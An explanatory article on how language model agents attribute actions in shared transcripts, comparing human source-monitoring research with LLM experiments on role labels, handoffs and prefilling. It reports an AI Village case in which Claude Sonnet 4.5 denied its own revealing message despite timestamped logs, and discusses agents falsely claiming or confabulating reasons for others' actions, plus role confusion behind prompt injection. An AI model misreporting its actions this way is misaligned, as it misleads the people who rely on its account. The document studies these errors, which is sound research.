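# How well language model agents can tell their own actions from those of others

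## How actions by different agents come to share one transcript

A language model agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a program, carries it out with a tool, and reads the result. Before each action, it reads a transcript containing its instructions, the earlier messages, and the actions so far with their results. When an agent works alone from start to finish, every action in the transcript is its own. But when agents work in teams or take over half-finished work from other models, the transcript also contains actions that others performed.

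Researchers have only recently begun to study whether agents can tell those actions from their own. They take some of their vocabulary from psychology, where "source monitoring" means working out whether a remembered item came from oneself, another person, or imagination. The question matters in practice because people ask agents what they did, and an agent that mistakes another agent's work for its own will answer wrongly without intending to deceive.

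### A file, a test run and a question

Suppose a software team has two roles, a developer and a tester. Agent A, the developer, edits dates.py to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. Agent B, the tester, runs the program's forty tests, and two fail. B's run (one continuous execution of one agent on one task) then ends because it has used up its budget. The software running the agents starts agent C as the new tester and gives it the whole transcript so far. Before C has done anything, the project's owner types, "What did you do?"

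One more detail will matter. A and C run on the same model, and B runs on a different one.

C might answer that it edited the file, ran the tests, did both, or has done nothing yet. All of these answers are possible because of what C's input contains.

### What the model receives

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) stress in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that instructions, user messages, tool outputs and the model's own earlier responses all reach it as one continuous string. Software divides the string with role labels, which show whether the text after them comes from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. Many models have another label for the reasoning they write before they answer. The company that serves the model adds the labels. If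 a user types an imitation of one, the model receives ordinary characters instead of the real label.

Agent C's string might open with the tester's instructions under the system label and the owner's bug report under the user label. Next come the edit command under the assistant label, the tool's confirmation, the test command under the assistant label, the test results, and the owner's question. The usual labels don't include one for "another assistant", so unless the software writes names into the text, the edit and the test run appear under the same label that C's own actions would.

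Some conventions make it even harder to tell who did what. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, tool results arrive as user messages, and a series of tool calls counts as a single assistant turn. If the software passes on A's and B's commands in that format, with no message from the owner between them, C reads the two agents' work as one turn by one assistant.

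Role labels are also a weaker signal inside the model than their place in the design suggests. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical snippets of neutral text in each role label and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label surrounded a token. They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored high as reasoning, even after they removed every label or put the entire conversation under the user label. Writing style had the same internal effect as the label and overrode it when the two disagreed. Ye and colleagues also describe a known behaviour of Claude models, which sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and in later turns obey it as though the user had sent it. So a model may get authorship wrong even when the label is present and correct.

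### Routes into the transcript

Agent C received its foreign actions through a handoff, the passing of unfinished work from one agent or run to another. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs as a way to save money. An expensive model such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3 starts a programming task, and the much cheaper Qwen3.8-27B finishes it. The receiving model always inherits the workspace, with every changed file, but the way it got the history varied.

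With in-context transfer, the software copies the earlier conversation into the new model's transcript and preserves the message roles, so the predecessor's responses and tool calls keep the assistant label. If the two models use different formats, the software converts the predecessor's visible text into the new model's format. With logfile transfer, the new model starts a fresh session and gets the path of a file with one record for each of its predecessor's turns, containing the response, the commands and their output. The new model reads the file with ordinary search commands, so the predecessor's actions appear as tool output rather than under the assistant label. Li and colleagues found neither method consistently better on cost and task success, but the two differ greatly in how clearly they separate the predecessor's actions from the new model's own.

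Software that routes requests among models, or falls back on another model after a refusal, can switch models mid-conversation without anyone having planned the handoff. For Claude, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* requires developers to append a turn by another company's model as text and tool calls, the same kinds of content that make up Claude's own turns.

In a group chat, an agent learns of other agents' actions through messages. The AI Village, a long-running experiment by the research initiative AI Digest, has 27 agents that share a chat and pursue common goals for eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, is an outside observer's account of it. At the start of a session, each agent's prompt states its identity and goal and includes recent chat, a memory file and a limited history of its computer use. The same string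 therefore contains both other agents' reports of their work and the agent's own notes.

Delegation adds another agent's actions to a transcript indirectly, through reports. A lead agent calls a sub-agent much as it would call a tool and gets back a report such as "I fixed the date parser and all tests pass", where "I" refers to the sub-agent. The lead agent's transcript then contains a first-person account of actions that appear nowhere else in it.

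Long tasks outgrow the amount of text a model can take in, so software replaces old turns with a summary, a step developers call compaction. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* lists compaction, injected system reminders and tool changes as common ways that software rewrites earlier turns. Summaries lose detail, and can easily lose track of who did what. For example, "Edited dates.py, two tests still failing" omits who edited the file, and a sentence that begins with "we" doesn't identify which agent acted.

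Memory files create the same risk across sessions. In the Village, an agent has to stop after 40 actions and decide what to add to its file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it, and the next session starts from the condensed version. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote there, "I inherit myself in summary form". If an agent copies a colleague's result into its notes without the colleague's name, in the next session it will read that result as part of its own past.

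In the last route, a person deliberately writes a turn and places it under the assistant label, which is usually called prefilling. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted a piece of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or a complete earlier turn in which the model seemed to have stated a preference. Safety researchers rely on such insertions to put a model into situations it would rarely reach by itself, such as being halfway through a harmful plan. Claude 4.6 and later models now reject a request that ends in a prefilled assistant turn, so outside researchers can't use the first two methods on them. These models still accept complete earlier turns, which Wang and colleagues used to test Claude Opus 4.6.

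### What remains of having acted

Because of how language models write, a model that edited a file has little that a model that only read about the edit lacks.

A model produces one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software outside the model then draws one and appends it to the string. The model receives the drawn token as input, just as it would a token that somebody had pasted in. The software stores the model's internal results for the text so far in a key-value cache, and the model uses them to compute what comes next without processing the whole transcript again.

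Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, states the property that matters here: for a fixed model, the cache is a deterministic function of the text and carries no information beyond it. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) includes a short proof by induction. A position in these models can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. In the lowest layer, an entry depends on nothing but the token and its place in the string. If the entries of one layer depend only on the text up to their own position, the same must hold for the next layer, which has nothing else to work from. The argument can also take the form of a rule for updating a state, as in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026):

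new state = G(state so far, next token)

Nothing in G stands for who chose the token.

Suppose two transcripts are identical, including their labels, but the model wrote the edit command in one and somebody inserted it in the other. The model's internal states are the same in both cases, and so is every later probability, including its chance of answering yes to "Did you do that?" The model therefore cannot tell the two cases apart by introspection. Real hardware adds a little rounding noise. When Zhang loaded a stored cache into the small model Qwen3-4B and compared the result with processing the text from scratch, all 24 tokens of the continuation matched, and the next-token scores differed by at most 0.02.

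If agent C's transcript reproduces A's exactly, including the instructions and reasoning, then C is in the same state at the end of the edit as A was. Had A continued, it would have had no information that C lacks. B's test command came from a different model, but C processes it with its own weights and ends up in the same state as if it had written the command itself. C might well have written the same command, since a command that starts a set of tests is a few tokens long and there are not many ways to write it.

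Some experiments suggest that models can draw on their earlier internal activity, but they don't show that authorship leaves its own trace there. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers added an artificial concept to a model's internal activity only while it processed an early turn, then removed it and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The probability of "yes" rose from about 0.8% to 39.9%, so the cache can influence what a model reports about its past. However, the concept was in the cache because the experimenters had altered the computation, and in ordinary use the text determines what the cache contains. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* presents evidence that some models can recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from the text they were given. But those representations also come back when the model re-reads the same text,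 whoever wrote it.

This argument covers only identical text, and a turn of any length written by someone else is seldom identical to what the model would have written. Because the model computes how likely each token was, it can detect text that is unusual for it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few continuations. They gave five models, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, answers written by each of the five, and every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Llama-3.1-70B could also report that somebody had supplied the opening of its answer, apparently by comparing the text with a topic it had settled on while reading the question. Such a comparison catches inserted text only if the text departs from that topic. G. and Lindsey note that their models are well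 behind the frontier and that they did not study agents, whose transcripts constantly mix the model's own text with files and tool output.

An agent can therefore identify its own actions by the labels and by how typical the text is of its model. When these fail, it needs evidence from outside its own processing, such as an execution log written by the software that carries out the actions.

### When the reasoning drops out

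The string is often incomplete because software removes reasoning from earlier turns. Claude Opus models before 4.5, Sonnet models before 4.6 and Haiku models up to 4.5 receive only the reasoning from the current turn, while Anthropic's newer models receive reasoning from all turns by default. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, its models began receiving reasoning from earlier turns by default with GPT-5.6.

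An agent can still lose access to earlier reasoning when the model changes. OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within one family, so GPT-5.6 can't use reasoning from GPT-5.5, or the reverse. Anthropic ties each block of reasoning to the conversation before it, to the model and, for some models, to the customer's account. A conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 continues without Fable's reasoning, but regains it if it returns to Fable. Some reasoning is also lost through oversight. The Chinese developer MiniMax complained that many applications failed to send its M2 model's earlier reasoning back to the model (quoted in Willison, 2025).

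An agent in this position sees its own past edit without the reasoning behind it, just as it sees an edit it inherited. If the owner asks why it changed a line, it has to infer a reason from the change, as a newcomer would. The state in which it made the edit is also gone, because the text that produced it no longer exists.

Missing reasoning can also accidentally help an agent identify its own turns. If the software keeps the agent's own reasoning but cannot carry over a predecessor's, turns with reasoning are the agent's own and turns without it may be the predecessor's. Handoffs from GPT-5.6 Sol in the experiments of Li and colleagues produce transcripts much like this, because that model does not expose its full reasoning and the software omits the field. It is less certain that an agent would use this clue. Ye and colleagues observe that many models deny having reasoned even when their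 reasoning is still in the transcript, although DeepSeek v4 and some Claude models can quote theirs.

### Whose action counts as "own"

Even with perfect information, C could not answer the owner's question without knowing what "you" refers to. If "you" means this run, C has done nothing. If it means the model, C edited dates.py, because agent A edited it and runs on the same model. If it means the assigned role, C ran the tests, because the tester ran them and C is now the tester.

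Each of these readings is reasonable. An investigator who wants to know which process changed a file means the run. A company comparing the quality of two models' code means the model, and a manager reading a shift report means the post, whoever held it. The run is the sensible default for checking an agent's account of its actions, if only because the account can be compared with an execution log. C could also avoid choosing between the readings by answering, "Nothing yet. Before I took over, one agent edited dates.py and another ran the tests."

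Studies differ in what they count as a model's own text, so their results do not automatically transfer. Wang and colleagues count text as the model's own only if the current model produced it in the current interaction. G. and Lindsey's entropy measurements concern which model produced the text. When the researchers told all five models to write as a pirate, or as a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. Role also had some influence, since within Llama-3.1-70B, entropy was lower when the persona reading the text matched the one that had produced it.

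An action's typicality can indicate which model produced it and, to some extent, in which role, but not in which run. A's edit will look to C like C's own work, especially if C is good at recognising its model's style. C could therefore recognise that style accurately, answer "I edited dates.py", and still mislead an owner who was asking about the run.

### Kinds of error, and a way to count them

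Suppose that an agent's own actions are those from the same run, and that C goes on to correct a second file. C makes a false claim if it says that it ran the tests, because another agent ran them. It makes a false disavowal if it denies having corrected the second file, and an omission if its report leaves out the correction without denying it. It makes an overclaim if it reports an action that nobody performed, such as a check of the documentation. The distinction between a false claim and an overclaim matters to the owner, who after hearing the false claim is still right to believe that the tests ran.

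Kozobarich recounts a clear case from the AI Village of an agent falsely denying its own action. During a game in which a secret dice roll made some agents saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in a progress update to the group chat that it was one of them. When another agent challenged it, Sonnet 4.5 denied having revealed anything. Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

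Experiments usually put the matter as a yes-or-no question about a turn: did you write this? Counting correct answers is misleading when own and foreign turns differ in number. If 90 of 100 turns are the model's own, a model that always answers "mine" scores 90% and has recognised nothing. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving both kinds of turn equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of own turns accepted + share of foreign turns detected)

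The model that always answers "mine" now scores ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as a coin toss. A model that correctly labels all of its own turns and 35 of 100 turns from others scores ½ × (100% + 35%) = 67.5%.

Those numbers are close to real ones. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 about inserted text that went against its preferences, it detected between 9% and 35% of it, depending on the method of insertion, and disowned none of its own text. Its highest balanced accuracy in this test was 67.6%. A model that disowned about a third of its own turns and missed about a third of the inserted ones would have had the same score, but Opus 4.5's only mistake was to accept inserted text as its own. It had to answer without reasoning first, and Wang and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound. Under the most favourable conditions they tried, it detected 95% of the inserted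 reasoning.

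## What research on human memory says about mistaking others' actions for one's own

People also accept other people's actions as their own, and psychologists have studied how this happens for decades. Their leading explanation is that human memory keeps no dependable record of who did what, so people reconstruct it from clues when asked, and the clues can mislead them.

### Working out where a memory came from

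In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a model of reality monitoring, their term for how people tell memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined. On average, memories of real events have more perceptual detail and more information about time and place, while memories of imagined events have more traces of mental work, such as the effort of forming an image. So someone who wonders whether they locked the door can check whether they remember the feel of the key or only the intention to turn it.

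Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, set out a broader framework that covers sources of every kind, including other people. Its central claim is that a memory typically has no label naming its source. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, explain how people infer the source instead. An event leaves features in memory, such as objects, colours, emotions and passing thoughts. When some of these come back later, the person compares them with what they expect a memory from a given source to be like. This comparison sometimes goes wrong because the features of different sources overlap. Some dreams, for example, are more vivid than some waking events. On this view, the same process produces both accurate and inaccurate attributions.

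People usually decide quickly where a memory came from. They can reason more slowly, for example by recalling that Frank was out of town on the night they seem to remember him talking at a party, but they tend to do so only when a mistake would have serious consequences. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people make more errors when they have little time or apply a lax standard, when their attention is divided during the event or while answering, and when the sources resemble each other.

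Whether someone correctly identifies the source of a memory also depends partly on what else they remember. Henkel and Franklin found in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects* that people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined if it looked like something they had actually seen or was related to it in meaning. People made more errors when there were more such lookalikes.

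### Watching an action and remembering having done it

Watching somebody perform an action makes people more likely to remember performing it themselves. This effect, called observation inflation, is the human error closest to an agent's false claim that it did what another did. Isabel Lindner, Gerald Echterhoff and colleagues described it in *Observation Inflation* (2010). The Association for Psychological Science's *False Memories of Self-Performance Result From Watching Others' Actions* reports that they had set out to study imagination and were "stunned" by the result.

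A later experiment indicates the size of the effect. Lindner, Schain and colleagues (2012), in *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?*, gave 58 students 40 short instructions such as "Shake the bottle". The students carried out half of them and only read the other half aloud. They then watched videos of somebody else performing some of the actions from each half, five times each. Two weeks later, in a surprise test, they had to say whether they had performed each action in the first phase, read it, or not encountered it. Students who had watched an actor of their own skin colour claimed to have performed 27% of the actions they had read and then seen on video, compared with 6% of those they had only read. They claimed only about 2% of entirely new actions, so they were not simply saying yes to everything.

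People can misremember performing an action even when they ordered someone else to do it. In *My Command, My Act* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), 24 participants chose actions and commanded the experimenter, who sat across the table, to perform them. Two weeks later, having commanded an action raised the rate of false "Yes, I did" answers by 31 percentage points. A second experiment, in which participants watched passively, found an effect of similar size. A lead agent is in a similar position to the participants who gave commands when it delegates a task to a sub-agent and later has to say which of them did it.

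Researchers disagree about the cause. Lindner and her co-authors favour motor simulation, in which watching a movement activates some of the same brain processes as making it. The memory then acquires a trace of movement that people later mistake for evidence that they acted. In the 2010 experiments, the effect persisted despite explicit warnings and even when the researchers removed the sensory overlap between doing and watching. The second result is hard to explain by similar-looking memories. In the 2012 experiment, watching raised false claims by 21 points when the actor shared the participants' skin colour and by 13 when she did not. This fits motor simulation, which other studies had found to be weaker when people watch members of other groups. A third set of participants watched an actor in black gloves, who should have been the easiest to tell apart from oneself if visual similarity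 were the cause. The increase there was 16 points, but it did not differ reliably from either of the other two, so it is only weak evidence about the role of visual similarity.

Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, tested two predictions of the motor account. The first is that people should mistake others' actions for their own more often than the reverse. Watching an action might leave a misleading memory of movement, but people who performed an action remember both seeing and feeling it, and have no memory suggesting that somebody else did it. The second is that keeping the body busy while watching should interfere with the simulation and reduce false claims of having performed the action.

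Participants took turns with a partner to form letters and simple shapes with their bodies, which left them little to remember in words. The next day they were asked to repeat either their own versions or their partner's. In the first experiment, they reproduced 19% of the partner's actions when asked for their own, and 17% of their own when asked for the partner's. In the second, the figures were 15% and 19%. Both kinds of error were more frequent than chance, which the researchers estimated by simulating participants who invented shapes on the spot. Participants who walked in place with exaggerated arm and leg movements while watching made about as many false claims as when they stood still (2.6 per person in both cases). In an earlier experiment by Lindner's group, by contrast, movements that conflicted with the observed action reduced false claims.

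In *Observation inflation as source confusion*, Neszmélyi and Pfister (2024) tested whether people also make the reverse error of attributing their own actions to a partner, in this case an artificial one. In an online game, 65 participants dragged objects into a box themselves, commanded an artificial agent called SAM to do it, or read the instruction. A day later, they claimed 26% of SAM's actions as their own and attributed 26% of their own actions to SAM. Neszmélyi and Pfister nevertheless think the results may be compatible with the motor account. If people simulate every action they watch, they have a lifetime's experience of movement traces left by watching, so they have no reason to treat such a trace as proof that they acted. They might take it only as a sign that an action took place, which would explain why they confuse doing with watching more often than doing with reading.

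Adults show no consistent bias towards claiming others' actions as their own, although young children do. The confusion to be explained therefore runs both ways. Motor traces may contribute to it, but from the evidence so far, it seems that any explanation has to include similarity between the two sources, oneself and the other person.

These experiments also suggest that the way people are asked what they did affects how often they claim someone else's actions. In Neszmélyi and Pfister's first experiment, which had 49 different participants, people could answer only that they had or had not performed an action, and they claimed 62% of SAM's actions as their own. The 26% came from a test that also offered "commanded", "read" and "new" as answers. In their third experiment, Lange and colleagues asked participants to perform every action that came to mind and then separately judge the source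 of each one. False claims fell to about one per person, no more than guessing would produce. But this worked only for actions that participants had watched with full attention. When they had been memorising digits or a tapping pattern while watching, careful checking the next day did not reduce the errors to that level, presumably because they had never stored the details they needed.

### Borrowed ideas

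People also mistake others' ideas for their own. The classic example is George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord", which had almost the same melody as an earlier song by another composer. According to LibreTexts' *Source Monitoring*, the judge in the copyright case ruled that Harrison had not copied it intentionally.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied this unconscious plagiarism in the laboratory in 1989. Groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each person then had to recall their own items and come up with new ones. Depending on the task, about 3% to 9% of the answers came from someone else in the group, most often the person who had spoken just before them. Later experiments also asked people to recall their partner's ideas. Lange and colleagues describe one in which participants credited their own ideas to their partner about twice as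 often as they claimed their partner's ideas as their own.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) replaced the partner with a chatbot. They asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then for a sentence explaining each idea. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, participants had to use text from the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They could paste and delete but not type. For the other half, the chatbot was unavailable. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and then did the same for the wording.

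People who had done everything themselves almost always knew it. The errors were concentrated where one party had the idea and the other wrote the sentence:

| Idea | Sentence | Source of idea correctly identified | Source of sentence correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Own | 38% | 79% |
| Own | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

The 38% is well below the 50% that guessing would give, so something besides forgetting led these people to the wrong answer, probably their own wording. They saw only the sentence during the test, and 58% of participants mentioned using writing style as a clue. Someone who recognises their own writing style will naturally suppose that the idea was theirs too.

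Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they remembered the source correctly. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who had written up the chatbot's idea rated their confidence about its source at 80 on average, only slightly below the 85 for work that was entirely their own. In this condition, confidence was even slightly lower for correct answers than for wrong ones. Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate remembering from guessing, and estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea in only 39% of cases and guessed in the rest.

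### The feeling of having acted, and the reasons people give

All these errors are about past actions. People rarely doubt that an action is their own while they are doing it, and psychologists have two main accounts of where this sense of being the one acting comes from.

On the first account, the brain uses a copy of each command it sends to the muscles to predict what the movement will look and feel like. If the sensations that follow match the prediction, the movement feels like one's own. The brain also damps sensations it has predicted, which explains why people can hardly tickle themselves. Around 1999, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert had people stroke their own palms by moving a robotic device. The touch felt more ticklish when the researchers delayed it by a fraction of a second, so that it no longer matched the prediction.

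Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued in 1999 that the feeling of having caused an action is an inference from prior thought. People have this feeling if they thought about the action just beforehand, the thought fits the action, and they see no other likely cause. To test this, Wegner and Wheatley had a participant and an accomplice move a computer cursor together over a picture full of small objects. On some trials the accomplice secretly forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop if they had heard the word "swan" in their headphones a few seconds earlier than if they had heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

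Both accounts could be true, because a person could use both kinds of evidence. The comparison needs a motor command and sensations from the body, while the inference needs only a thought, an event and their order, all of which can appear in a written record.

People will also explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at once. In the other swapped trials they usually explained the choice, sometimes with details that only the wrong photograph contained. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers rated the explanations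 for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those for swapped choices and those for real ones. This effect is called choice blindness, and researchers have since tested language models with swapped choices.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had offered a general explanation for such answers in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings in a row was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all rejected the suggestion when the researchers made it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, and that when asked for a reason, they give a plausible one, often the same one an onlooker would give.

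A language model agent shows the equivalent, confabulated agency, when it gives reasons or intentions for an action or choice that was not its own. Agent C could give a sensible reason for A's edit to dates.py by reading the code. Nisbett and Wilson's work is a reason not to treat that explanation as evidence that C made the edit, since it would be weak evidence even if C had made it.

### What this predicts for agents

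If agents also infer authorship from features of the text, they should make more mistakes when the sources are similar. C runs on the same model as A but not B, so it should mistake A's edits for its own more often than B's. A fair test would keep the labels and the task fixed and vary only the model that produced the other agents' turns.

The chatbot experiment suggests that if C inherits a plan from another agent and writes all the code for it, C may well claim the plan too, because the code is in C's own style, as the sentences were in the participants' own words. Wegner and Wheatley's account suggests the opposite case, in which C forms the intention and another agent acts on it. Suppose C's transcript contains its own stated intention to run the tests, followed at once by a test run that another agent started. The thought came first and fits the action, and no other cause is visible,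 so C should claim that test run more readily than one it had never planned.

Delay is harder to reproduce with agents, because a person's memory loses detail over two weeks while a stored transcript stays the same. As an agent's task goes on, more text accumulates between the action and the question, and eventually the history is compacted into a summary. These two changes could have quite different effects, so experimenters should vary them separately, for example by adding irrelevant text in one condition and summarising the history in another. A summary that leaves out names is the closest to human forgetting, because the details are permanently lost.

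The third prediction concerns role labels, which give agents an advantage because human memories typically have no such record of their source. A model that relies on these labels should make mistakes when they are misleading, for example by claiming inherited actions that appear under the assistant label. This could explain why Claude Opus 4.5 accepted most of the text that Wang and colleagues inserted under its label but disowned none of its own, whereas adults in the memory experiments erred about equally in both directions. If software copies the history into a plain log or a summary without the labels, the model should wrongly disown some of its own actions as well as claim some of others'. Its balanced accuracy should also fall, unless style alone is enough to tell the writers apart.

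In an earlier study that Lindner and colleagues describe, people were less likely to falsely claim others' actions as their own when they could see the actor's face and paid attention to it. Putting an agent's name beside each action might reduce the same error in language models, provided that the model uses the name.

Experimenters should also choose the answer options carefully. People made more than twice as many false claims when they chose between "I did it" and "I did not" as when they chose from a list of possible sources. An agent may likewise make fewer false claims if it can answer "another agent did it" or "I can't tell from the transcript", so a yes-or-no test could overstate how often it mistakes others' actions for its own.

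### Where the comparison breaks down

Experiments on people are useful for deciding what to test in agents, but not for predicting agents' error rates, because human memory and agent memory work too differently.

Lindner's dissertation *Observation inflation* reports that people remember actions they performed 20% to 30% better than actions they only read about. This advantage persists when they act with their eyes closed, so it does not depend on having seen the action. Repeating the movement just before the test improves memory further, but only if they use the same hand as before. A language model has no such trace of having acted, because identical text puts it in the same internal state whoever wrote it. The human brain also compares the predicted results of an action with the actual ones, and a good match is a sign that it sent a command to the muscles. A language model does something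 a little like this when it predicts each token before receiving it. But it does so for every token, including those written by users, tools and other agents, so a good match is only a sign that the text is typical of the model.

The reasoning that a language model writes before it acts is a closer counterpart to the traces of mental effort in Johnson and Raye's model. Unlike a memory of effort, this reasoning is text, so software can delete it between turns or carry over reasoning from another agent.

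Participants in Lange and colleagues' experiments could not recover details they had failed to store, however carefully they checked. An agent whose full transcript is still in its input can reread every action word for word. Asking an agent to check should therefore help more than asking a person, as long as the transcript records who did what.

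## Experiments on remembering the source of words and choices

Researchers have adapted some of these memory experiments for language models, asking them where a word came from or which of two answers they chose. A model can answer correctly in two ways. It can find a record of the source in the transcript, such as a role label, a name or the user's original message. Or it can recognise its own work by judging whether the text is what it would have written.

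Looking up and recognising fail under different conditions. Agent C can look up who edited dates.py only if the transcript records it and C checks. It can recognise the editor by style only if the candidates write differently, which A and C may not, since they run on the same model. Most experiments so far have tested looking up, although researchers often describe them as tests of memory or self-knowledge.

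### Who supplied the word?

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a task from research on people. The model receives either two words and copies the second, or one word and a blank, which it fills with a word of its own. Each case makes up half of the trials. The model then has to label the second word "external" (provided by the user) or "internal" (generated by the model) and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

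The model writes the second word in its own reply in both cases, so the word always appears under the assistant label, and the label doesn't show who chose it. The only difference is whether the user's message contains a word or a blank. The task is therefore about who chose the word, not who wrote it down. Zindulka and colleagues similarly asked people who had the idea as well as who wrote the sentence.

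All six were open models from 2025 or earlier. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each size was tested in a standard form and a form trained to run on less precise numbers. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and a version of Llama 4.

Ranjan and colleagues first tested the models immediately after each pair. In the single-turn design, the model completed the pair, judged the source and rated its confidence in one reply. In the chained design, it did so in successive turns of one conversation. All six models identified their own words 100% of the time in both designs. Their accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 identified 94.4% of them in the single-turn design and 100% in the chained one, but the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma identified only 47.9% in the chained design.

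The perfect score for own words is limited evidence that a model can recognize them, because a model that always answered "internal" would get the same score, and most of the models tended to give that answer. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma's balanced accuracy in the chained design was about 74%.

Some of the errors on supplied words began with miscopying. In the single-turn design, the same Gemma model replaced the supplied word with a different one 63% of the time. If it then answered "internal", it was arguably right, since it had made up the word in its reply. It identified the source correctly in all 53 cases where it copied the word correctly. In the chained design, which split the task into steps, it miscopied only about 10% of the words, but it identified the source of just 53.5% of those it copied correctly.

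### The same question after a delay

In the delayed design, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs before being asked about sources. It then received new instructions in the same conversation, followed by a series of test words. Each test word was the first word of an earlier pair, and the model had to say where the second word had come from. In half the conditions, it received feedback after every item. The experiment used 200 conversations for each model in each condition and produced 72,000 answers.

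| Delayed test | Own words correct | Supplied words correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| Average | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

Most of the models' better score for supplied words comes from a preference for answering "external". Without feedback, they gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and also for 62% of their own. In 376 of 400 conversations, one of the 27-billion Gemma models attributed every one of its own words to the user. The format of the test may have encouraged this. The user always provided the test word, so a model that judged that word instead of its missing partner would answer "external" every time. This explanation is simpler than that of Ranjan and colleagues, who interpret the better score through Johnson and Raye's theory, in which perceived items leave richer detail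 in memory than imagined ones.

A standard statistic separates the ability to tell two sources apart from a preference for one answer:

d′ = z(share of own words called own) − z(share of supplied words called own)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the model can't tell the sources apart. A d′ of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct on each kind of word, if the model favours neither answer. Without feedback, most models scored close to 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with 2.0 on the shorter lists and 1.6 on the longer ones.

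These are poor results for a task that a person with the conversation on screen could do almost perfectly, by finding the pair and checking for a blank. The models may not always have been able to do this, because Ranjan and colleagues ran them in a program called Ollama with its default limit on conversation length, and they don't report whether every conversation fitted. If one was too long, the model would not have had access to the earliest pairs. The delayed test is therefore weak evidence about agents built on current models, which can take in far more text.

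Feedback removed the preference for "external" but on average did not improve the models' ability to tell the sources apart. This is surprising, because the feedback after a supplied word explicitly labeled the item "perceived", which gave the transcript a second record of the source. Feedback also made the models worse at copying, multiplying the odds of a mistake by 3.7 on the shorter lists and by more on the longer ones.

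Individual models changed in opposite directions. On the shorter lists, Llama 3.3's d′ rose to 2.3, while that of the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma fell to −0.95, meaning that Gemma called supplied words its own more often than words it had produced. Reversing all of Gemma's answers would have made about two-thirds of them correct.

Ranjan and colleagues did not establish why this happened. The position of the feedback may have contributed, because each verdict appeared at the top of the message that contained the next item. A model that applied the verdict to that next item would be wrong slightly more often than right, because in a shuffled list of five of its own words and five supplied words, the next item is of the other kind five times in nine. That imbalance is too small to explain the whole reversal.

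In the immediate tests, the models gave higher confidence ratings to correct answers than to wrong ones. In the delayed test, the average difference in confidence between correct and wrong answers within a conversation was 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Correct answers got slightly higher ratings than wrong ones without feedback and slightly lower ratings with it.

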